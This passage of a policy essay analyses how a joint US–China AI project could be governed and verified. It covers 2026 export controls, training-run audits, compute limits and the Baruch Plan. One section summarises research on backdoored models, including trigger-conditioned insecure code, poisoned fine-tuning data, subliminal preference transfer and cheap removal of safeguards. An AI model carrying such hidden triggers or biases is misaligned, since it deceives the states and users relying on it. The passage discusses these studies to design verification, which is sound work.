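Politics can still affect the second condition. The board has been considering Iran's safeguards record for most of the time since 2003, so Iran, which has the best-known complaint about fuel supply, could seldom have used the reserve. Transport is another weak point, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China before it could count on moving the uranium out.

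A joint AI project could keep a similar reserve by storing an encrypted copy of its current model, and some chips to run it, in a third country. An official would have to release them when fixed conditions were met. Uranium keeps for decades, but the project would have to replace the stored model whenever it put out a new one. The fuel reserve could serve only one of the world's 400 or so reactors. An AI reserve on that scale might keep a small country's hospitals supplied with AI but would do very little for China.

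### How Washington controlled access in 2026

Paid access to American models turned out to be easy for the US government to withdraw, although President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 looked mild. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner, and could work with it to choose the first "trusted partners". The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

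Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law instead. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the recalled commercial model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the model's safeguards.

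Access was restored in stages, and the whole episode took 18 days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The first users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review.

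Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had concluded that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads a reply never sees the weights or the code, and that the company has therefore released no technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The restrictions ended a week later, but the legal doubts had not protected anyone from them while they were in force.

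The government did not return to a purely voluntary system. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

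*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in mid-October nobody outside the process could tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An international project would share models with foreign governments by design, and its American contractor might already be working under unpublished rules that forbid this.

The events of June are also the best available evidence of how fast access can end. If China had closed its own laboratories and relied on paid access to the model, it would have lost that access within hours of a letter it had no right to read. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects other countries to be reluctant to give up Chinese models now that they have seen an effective "kill switch" for American ones.

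### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

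The Chinese draft takes almost the opposite approach to the American order of June, which cut off use of a model whose weights never left the company. The draft would control overseas deployment of restricted models but exempt use through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers of new open-source exports and Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing.

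ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. This requirement began immediately, although the final rules were to follow a consultation that closed on 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

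The exemption for online use may not last. AsiaOne also reports that by July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would be subject to both governments' rules on sharing technology. Merging DeepSeek with an American company would transfer Chinese methods abroad, which would probably require a Chinese licence. Each side's engineers would need American permission to see controlled technology. The founding treaty would have to override both systems, and each government would want to know that the other's exemption was as hard to revoke as its own.

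### Who approves the model's rules

Developers train a model to follow written rules of conduct, which they call a constitution or a model spec. The rules might require the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, to answer political questions evenly, or to obey the developer over the customer. In a joint project, the rules could also specify whom the model serves when the project's members disagree.

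Forethought's draft makes the limits on this document a major decision. Its example is a limit that would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The founders have just enough votes to approve the limits, and to change them later, by themselves.

A rival could object that a model loyal to all nine founders would satisfy that wording. The members also vote only on constraints, so the contractor would presumably write the rest of the text. If the contractor were American, a company under American law would write most of it. Better wording would forbid the model to favour or disadvantage any state or group of states, inside or outside the project, and would require China's consent to any change in that clause.

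Publishing the full rules would let outsiders compare the model's behaviour with them, but it would not prove that the developer had trained the model on those rules and no others.

### One base model, two versions

Goldstein and Salib propose giving each sponsor its own version of the model, which would avoid part of this argument. The laboratory would first train a base model, the general system produced by the long and expensive stage of training. It would then fine-tune two copies, training each a little further on a smaller set of examples, so that one suits American politics and values and the other suits Chinese ones. The two governments would not have to agree on the model's answers about Taiwan or the Communist Party.

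The United States and China would still have to agree that their versions were equally good. If the laboratory's American staff did the fine-tuning, they could hold back a useful technique from the Chinese version. Each country could prevent this by fine-tuning its own copy of the base model at home. The draft Chinese export rules might then make it hard for Americans to examine China's version, because China could not export the version's core technology if it had used key sensitive national data.

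Private fine-tuning also weakens any promise about safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's commercial models with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Either government could do the same to its copy in private.

Both versions would inherit whatever was already in the base model. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that preferences can also pass between related models through data that seems unrelated to them. They gave one model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when the two models started from the same or closely matched base, as the American and Chinese versions would. If Chinese engineers saved money by training their version on the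 American version's output, they might import its preferences without seeing anything suspicious in the data.

### How a model could favour one state

A model can favour a country without anyone intending it. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on foreign-policy scenarios, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. It is hard to say whom this favours, since a Chinese general might find the advice too timid and an American general might find it reckless. Both might suspect that the bias was deliberate.

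Deliberate favouritism could be much narrower. A model might usually write sound software but leave a security flaw in one in a thousand of the programs it wrote for a Chinese ministry. It might also give Chinese chip designers slightly worse advice. Neither bias would be visible in ordinary use.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) showed that such conditional behaviour can survive later training. The models in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models, and training against examples of it sometimes taught a model to hide it better. Fine-tuning the model domestically would therefore give China some control over its version but would not assure it that the base model was free of hidden behaviour.

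Two studies found limits to screening training data as a defence. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), had Claude write harmful training data for a small model as a stress test. After enough attempts, some of the data passed the screen and still made the model misbehave. Clarke and colleagues, in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), found that in small models, poisoned examples that had little effect on their own could produce a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples.

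Neither experiment tried to make a frontier model loyal to a country, so how hard that would be remains uncertain. But the second result is a problem for a project that pools data from several governments, because inspectors who approved each government's contribution separately could miss their combined effect. They would have to test a model trained on the whole mixture.

### What a rival could check

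A rival could learn from joint training records what went into the model. As with the AI agents' logs, the project could give every member digital fingerprints during training, covering each batch of data, each version of the code and each saved copy of the weights, so that nobody could alter the records later without being noticed. Members could also confirm that the model in use was the one the recorded run produced, with no extra training since.

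Inspectors could check that the records are true by repeating parts of the run. They would start from one saved copy of the weights, apply the recorded data and code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the members would have to agree in advance how close a match must be.

Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the inspectors repeat 100 of them at random, which takes about 1% of the original computing. If a cheat had falsified 500 segments, the inspectors would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. With ten false segments, the chance falls to about 10%. A short burst of secret training near the end might require falsifying no more than ten, so the inspectors should always repeat the last stages in full.

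Even a perfect repeat of the training only shows that the recorded data produce the recorded model. If someone had put harmful examples into the data before the project logged the data, every repeat would reproduce the hidden preference they caused.

Testing the finished model is therefore still necessary, and it works well against crude favouritism. Testers could pose as an American customer and as a Chinese customer and ask the model the same engineering questions. If the model answered correctly 90% of the time for one customer and 88% for the other, about 3,800 questions from each would usually be enough to reveal the gap. Testers would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears in one request out of 100,000, which a government could easily afford.

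Secret triggers are much harder to find. If a model favoured one state only after reading a particular string of 12 letters, testers who checked a billion strings a day would need about 260,000 years to try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues went further in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. A rival could worry about this method even if nobody had used it.

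Testers audit a model better when they can examine its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One small contest with a 2025 model is not conclusive, but it suggests that a rival with only paid access to a model could not properly audit it.

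It also matters who tests the models. Under the American order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models need special treatment. China could hardly accept that agency's assurance. MacCarthy would prefer a neutral technical body to set the standards and authorised auditors to test every country's models against them. His tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A joint project would have to add a test for national loyalty, and let each great power write some of the questions and keep them secret until the test is run.

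A rival that inspected the joint model and found no sign that it favoured another state would still face some risk. It could reduce the damage by having an older model of its own check the code the joint model writes, and by keeping the joint model away from its missile controls and ciphers.

### Military use

A project that bans military use looks the most peaceful, but the ban is difficult to enforce. The project could refuse a request to design a warhead, but an army's request to plan deliveries of spare parts looks much like a supermarket's. Inmarsat had to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, yet American-led forces used its satellites in the Gulf War of 1991. Inmarsat's general counsel later argued that forces acting under the UN Security Council could use them.

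A ban would also bind some members more tightly than others. The project can read the requests of a state that uses the model through a paid API, but it cannot see what a state does with a private copy. If the United States could run the model on its own machines while China used an API, inspectors could monitor China's use but would have to trust the United States. Beijing would probably regard such a ban as a way to disarm China. It would also remember that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping only two limits on military use.

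Equal access is easier for a rival to believe because it does not depend on self-restraint. Goldstein and Salib argue that if both powers have the same powerful AI, the existing balance between them survives. Their argument is good for the models themselves but weaker for their military use, since a country with more drones, better data or more chips would gain more from the same system.

The treaty would also need to require that each model be released to both powers at the same hour. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever has it first to repair its own networks and break into others. The American order offers the government up to 30 days of access before other partners, and in June the first approved users of Mythos 5 were American infrastructure operators. A month's head start in a joint project would undo much of the equality between the two powers. Japan, India and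 Taiwan, which would get each model later or not at all, would have reason to object to the whole arrangement.

Forethought's draft has no general rule on military use. It aims to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" and leaves deployment to a two-thirds vote, so the founders could approve the model for their own armed forces and refuse it to China's. The founders would also pledge not to use AI against any country's sovereignty. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it would see American help to Taiwan in a war as a breach of that pledge, but Washington would not. A rival would have to assume the model was available to the other side's armed forces from the first day.

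The United States and China might both accept a few narrow prohibitions. According to AsiaOne, they have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. Neither could easily inspect the other's launch procedures, but each has its own reasons not to let a model start a nuclear war, particularly a model that the other side helped to train.

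## National projects run alongside the joint one

A rival could have equal votes, equal computing power and an unbiased copy of every joint model, and still fall behind if the leading state trained a better model at home. Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint US–China laboratory addresses this worry most directly, by aiming to make the laboratory the best in the world.

### Why the joint laboratory would have to be the best

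Goldstein and Salib reach that conclusion in five steps:

1. An AI model is software, so the country in the lead can give its rival a copy at almost no cost.
2. If it does, the rival catches up at once, and neither country gains a decisive military advantage from having the best model.
3. A promise to share is not enough, because either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.
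4. If the two countries jointly run the best laboratory in the world, each can be sure that the model it receives is at the frontier.
5. The laboratory can stay the best because both governments would put their AI investments into it. That would buy the world's largest stock of compute and attract the top researchers from both countries.

The fourth step assumes what the third put in doubt. To be the best in the world, the joint model has to be better than every secret model as well as every public one. Chinese testers could compare it with everything American companies sell, but not with a model that nobody has announced. If China could establish that no secret model existed, it could also trust a simple promise to share, and would not need a joint laboratory for reassurance.

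The fifth step is more useful because it leaves a cheat with fewer chips and researchers to build a secret model, though it cannot prove that no such model exists. China could check this roughly, because large numbers of scientists are hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. If well-known AI researchers turned down the best-paying laboratory in the world and then stopped publishing, Chinese analysts would probably notice.

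A hidden project could still win with far fewer resources. The United States would receive the joint model by right and could train its copy further in private, without sharing what it learned with the joint laboratory. The secret version might need to be better at only a few things, such as breaking into computer networks.

A good idea can also make up for a shortage of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, cites a 2024 estimate that the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2. A hidden laboratory that kept a similar advance secret could keep up with a joint laboratory that had seven times as much compute.

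### Three rules for outside work

The strictest rule would ban all frontier training outside the project, as the Multinational AGI Consortium would above 10^24 operations. MacAskill's draft for Forethought sets the limit at 10^27 and lets a member exceed it if the project approves the run and can verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project can also change the limit.

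Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but the draft's list of them doesn't include approving outside training runs or changing the limit. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could use its 52% to approve its own outside training, refuse China's and set the limit for both. Adding them to the list would be an easy improvement, although the founders together would still have the two-thirds needed.

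The best argument for a ban on national projects comes from the American delegate Bernard Baruch's June 1946 speech on atomic energy, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Baruch said that if only an international authority may do dangerous work, visible work by anyone else is "an unambiguous danger signal". Inspectors would not have to decide what a plant was for. Similarly, if no state may run a large training cluster, inspectors who find one would not need to know what it is training.

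A milder rule would permit national projects but require states to declare them. Inmarsat's convention, for example, required members to give notice of competing satellite systems, but the organisation could respond only with a non-binding opinion. National-security systems were exempt from notice, so the Soviet Union could join without giving anything up. An AI project could copy the notice requirement but not the exemption, because a secret national-security model is what a rival fears.

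Under a declaration rule, China could keep its own laboratories as insurance. But the United States would keep its laboratories too, and would probably keep its best staff and ideas there. Inspectors would also have to look inside every declared site to tell permitted work from forbidden work. It might help to cap national training runs at, say, a tenth the size of the project's latest run. This would fit MacAskill's wish for joint runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

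The last option is to have no rule. Goldstein and Salib do not propose a ban on outside work, and rely instead on the laboratory's size and budget. This avoids inspections, but the laboratory would not stay the best for long if American companies kept outspending it.

A ban would give the project a monopoly, which can itself look hostile. Moscow objected to Intelsat's claim to be the single commercial satellite system. MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly for safety, but he also writes that the plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. A reader in Beijing would struggle to tell this from a plan to keep China behind. China would have much less reason to object to a monopoly if it owned half of it, as it would with Goldstein and Salib's laboratory.

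### What inspectors would have to find

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to postpone superintelligence, but a ban on training outside a joint project would need much the same checks. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any above 10^22.

The coalition would first have to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and informants. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so smaller clusters would be too slow to be worth hiding.

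Small errors in the count would matter. Suppose inspectors had to account for chips equivalent to 10 million H100s and missed 1% of them. At half speed, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10^27 operations in under eight months. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock.

Inspectors would then check what the known chips were doing, starting with whether they were running existing models or training new ones. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run between the two thresholds, and the state would have to disclose the code, the data and the planned amount of computation. Inspectors could not take any data away. The coalition could also ask for copies of the model during training.

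The draft is weaker on surprise inspections of suspicious sites. They need approval from its executive council, which acts by consensus. Read on its own, that rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

The third set of checks covers research, because states could otherwise get round a limit on compute by improving their methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to be practical. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique, it would be evidence of secret research.

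The lower the limit, the harder it is to detect cheating. A 100-day run of 10^27 operations needs about 234,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $7.3 billion, and they would draw roughly 330 megawatts including cooling. A run of 10^24 needs only 234 chips, which would cost about $7.3 million and use about as much power as a large supermarket. Forethought's higher limit would be much easier to police than the Multinational AGI Consortium's, but it would let every member train national models with a thousand times as much computation.

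### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today.

| When | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 | 234,000 |
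| In two years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 26,000 |
| In four years | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2,900 |
| In six years | 1.4 × 10^24 | 320 |

To keep covering the same models, the project would have to cut its limit each year to a third of the previous year's. Inspectors would soon be visiting universities and ordinary companies. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

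Progress could also be much faster. MacAskill describes a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Two or three chips could then do the work of the 234,000, and no chip-tracking system could find them.

A joint project would make this problem worse for itself, because it would exist partly to do the research into better methods that Scher and colleagues want to stop everywhere. Each improvement would reduce the number of chips that a cheat had to hide, and the project's staff could take the idea home. The members could allow such research only on the project's premises, which would at least make secret research easier to recognise.

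### Paying in by steps

Members could also make a hidden project harder to afford by raising their contributions to the joint one in steps. MacAskill proposes selling part of the equity in stages to finance successive training runs, the largest of which he expects to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. He wants to raise money and stay well ahead of competitors, but large enough payments would also leave each member with less to spend in secret.

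Suppose the leading state can spend $400 billion a year on frontier AI, and its payments make up 52% of the project's budget.

| Year | Leading state pays in | Project's budget | Left for a hidden project | Hidden budget as a share of the project's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $192 billion | $300 billion | 156% |
| 2 | $200 billion | $385 billion | $200 billion | 52% |
| 3 | $300 billion | $577 billion | $100 billion | 17% |

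Paying in steps also limits each member's risk. If the United States did not make its second payment, China could withhold its own and would lose only its first.

The last column understates the risk because chips last for several years. If the leading state secretly spent all its spare money on chips, it would have spent $600 billion by the third year, about half the joint project's $1,154 billion, though more of its chips would be old. A slow start would therefore give a cheating state time to build up a reserve, so inspectors would have to track chips from the first year. A hidden project with only 17% of the joint project's compute could still overtake it by finding an improvement as large as the transformer.

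Budgets are also easier to disguise than chips. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project without most of Congress knowing what the money was for. It would be safer for members to contribute chips rather than money, because the other members can count them.

### The Baruch Plan

The order in which rivals make concessions can matter as much as the concessions themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in 1946. On 14 June, Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan for atomic energy, an amended version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, to a new United Nations commission. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants among nations so that if one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would not be far behind.

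Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted the authority to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge" because an agency that did not understand the latest methods might not recognise a state's misuse of them. Goldstein and Salib also want their laboratory to be the best, but for a different reason.

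The speech left the exact stages to a later charter, but the order was broadly this:

1. The states would negotiate and ratify a treaty. Until then, the United States would disclose only what the others needed to understand its proposals.
2. The authority would start work. One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would give it the information it needed to operate.
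3. The authority would take over dangerous activities in stages, and the United States would give up national control as each stage required.
4. Once the controls were working and penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over everything it knew about making atomic energy.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the early survey as part of a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed secret information at the start, while the United States would have given up little and lost very little if it abandoned the process halfway. Soviet generals would also have seen a survey of their mines as a list of targets, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs.

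Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over Security Council votes on punishing violations. He argued there would be no time for debate. Another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but a state that seized one of the authority's plants might do it in 12 months. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only serious punishment would have been a threat of war.

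The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946), which reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, Gromyko would consider enforcement measures only after that. Each state's own laws would set the penalties, and the veto would remain. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said it obscured the basic issue, inspection.

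Each plan would have left the other side exposed if the process had stopped halfway.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Still has its bombs | Has destroyed its bombs |
| Soviet Union | Has revealed its uranium supplies | Still has its secrets and its own bomb programme |

Moscow saw the plan as American control under another name. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14, 106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko said that the proposals were one-sided and aimed to secure one country's monopoly in atomic energy. He said they put off the ban on weapons indefinitely, while continued bomb production served as a means of political pressure. He also objected that removing the veto assumed from the beginning that the great powers would be the most likely to cheat.

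His most important objection concerned who would run the authority. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority. The UN commission's vote in December 1946 supports him on this point, since ten members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand reports that the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky later called the proposed agency "an international trust dominated by the United States".

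Moscow did make some concessions. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject all verification. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1948 the Soviet Union was willing to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time.

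But neither government was likely to give up the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build one, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it. In Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a growing number of prominent officials wanted to keep the monopoly. Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, argued that the Soviets would need another one to two decades to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for so many reasons that no single one was decisive. A fairer order of concessions would probably not have saved the plan, but it would have made the plan harder to refuse.

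### Who moves first when the lead is seven months

MacAskill's draft would require a concession from China early, as Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept a survey early. China would have to stay below the training limit to remain in good standing, but the project's permanent terms might not come until five years after AGI. The United States would also make some early concessions, since all the founders would have shutdown switches, but none would be in Beijing.

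Groves thought the United States had a lead of at least ten years, so he could expect it to outlast slow talks. A country that leads in AI by about seven months can't expect the same. Suppose the United States has that lead over China, an agreement takes 12 months to carry out, and both countries progress at the same speed until they stop training. If China stops at the start and the United States stops at the end, the gap grows from seven months to 19. If the United States stops at the start and China stops at the end, China catches up after seven months and finishes five months ahead. If they stop on the same day, the gap stays at seven months until the United States shares its model.

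Stopping together is the safest option, but the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an equal concession. Suppose, as before, that the leading state's companies have 100 units of compute and the rival's have 25. If both sides handed over 25 units, the rival would have none left and the leader would still have 75. If both handed over half, the leader would have 50 and the rival 12.5. A rival should therefore insist that both sides give up the same percentage of their compute rather than the same amount.

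A survey of chips would raise the same difficulty as the survey of uranium, because a list of secret data centres would show the other side which sites to target with missiles and cyberattacks. Each government could first list all its sites and publish only a digital fingerprint of the list. The governments could then take turns revealing a few sites at a time. If the process broke down, each would have exposed only some of its sites.

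The two countries could also share models gradually. The United States would first hand over a seven-month-old model, about as good as China's own. Each month, both countries would place another seventh of their chips under joint inspection, and the United States would shorten the delay by a month. After seven months, China would receive each model as soon as it was finished. If either side walked out halfway, it would have gained about one month on the other since the last exchange.

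This schedule would be easier for both governments to start than Baruch's or Gromyko's, but it would leave some American chips uninspected until the final month. The United States could use those chips to train a better model than the models it was handing over. China would therefore have good reason to keep its own laboratories ready to restart until inspectors had counted the last seventh.

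## Whether the leading state and its rival could accept the same design

Nobody can force a great power into a joint project, so the leading state must prefer the design to building the most advanced AI alone, and the rival must prefer it to racing, stealing the models or sabotaging the data centres. Many safeguards make the project more acceptable to one state and less acceptable to the other. A Chinese veto, for example, makes the project safer for Beijing but less attractive to Washington.

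### How much room there is for a bargain

A rough calculation shows when any bargain is possible. It borrows from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses.

Let the joint project be worth 100 in total. A race is worth less on average, because governments in a hurry are more likely to lose control of their AI. Let e be the fraction of the value that racing destroys in this way, and p the chance that the leading state wins and takes whatever is left. If its share of the joint project is s, the leading state joins when

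s ≥ (1 − e)·p,

and the rival joins when

1 − s ≥ (1 − e)·(1 − p).

The share covers everything a state wants from the project, including money, use of the models and control over them. Suppose p is 80% and e is 10%. The leading state can expect 0.9 × 80% = 72% from racing, so it wants at least 72% of the project. The rival can expect 18%, so it will let the leading state have at most 82%. Any split that gives the leading state between 72% and 82% suits both.

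| Change to the example | Least the leading state accepts | Most the rival lets it have | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 82% | 10 points |
| Leading state has a 90% chance of winning | 81% | 91% | 10 points |
| Racing destroys 30% of the value | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Leading state sees no extra danger in racing | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Racing also brings attacks that cost the leading state 10 and the rival 5 | 62% | 87% | 25 points |
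| Leading state puts its chance at 90%, rival puts it at 70% | 81% | 73% | None |

The rival must also believe that it will keep its share. In the first row, the leading state can offer it at most 28%. If the rival thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that the leading state will eventually take everything, even that offer is worth less to it than racing. Chips on the rival's own soil and a copy of the weights make a bargain more likely because they lower its estimate of that chance.

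Forethought lists bureaucracy first among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one. If delay and deadlock wasted more than 10% of the project's value, the first row would leave no room for a bargain.

### The lead, the fear and the threat of attack

A bigger lead does not by itself rule out a deal, since it raises both limits by the same amount. A deal becomes harder when each side thinks it is doing better than the other believes. Public statements show signs of this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators had claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times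 reports. Both sides may be boasting, but if they believe their claims, each will ask for more than the other will give.

A growing lead causes a different problem, because the leading state will want to wait for better terms while the rival should want to settle early, before its chance of winning shrinks.

Fear of losing control of AI creates more room for a deal only if the leading state shares it. President Trump called AI safety concerns a "hoax" in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had again called for an industry-wide slowdown and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. If Trump means it, the fourth row of the table is closer to the truth than the first.

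In China, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned on 16 November that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own opinion. It does not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies are not doing so. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

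MacAskill argues that if American leaders think AI matters about as much as electricity did, they will mostly care about sharing the cost. If they take an intelligence explosion seriously, they will give up much more for a deal, but other countries will also make more extreme threats. He thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that an international project is more likely if they hold the second.

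The threat of attack makes developing AI alone less attractive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. MacAskill lists similar threats among the reasons the United States might agree to share control. Friendly countries could also close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start their own programme and threaten to sell the model weights to China.

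A rival's threats to attack the leading state's data centres are dangerous to rely on. The leading state may respond by hiding and hardening the data centres, which would make a later inspection agreement harder, and an attack could start the war that the project was meant to prevent. The threats also deter less as the value of AI grows, since a loss of 10 matters a lot if AI is worth 100 but very little if it is worth 1,000.

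### The case for an allied project

MacAskill would satisfy the leading state first. Of the qualities he wants in a project, he ranks political feasibility first, a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time second, and a guarantee that no single country controls superintelligence third. He thinks most of the benefit comes from the monopoly and from keeping the leading state from becoming a dictatorship, and a coalition of democracies could in principle achieve both without China's trust.

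The expected sequence also favours a small group. Advocates inside the United States would persuade it to open talks, while a few other democracies would form a coalition beforehand to bargain together. The United States and the coalition would reach a deal, then invite everyone else to join. Intelsat's founders followed much the same sequence and moved quickly.

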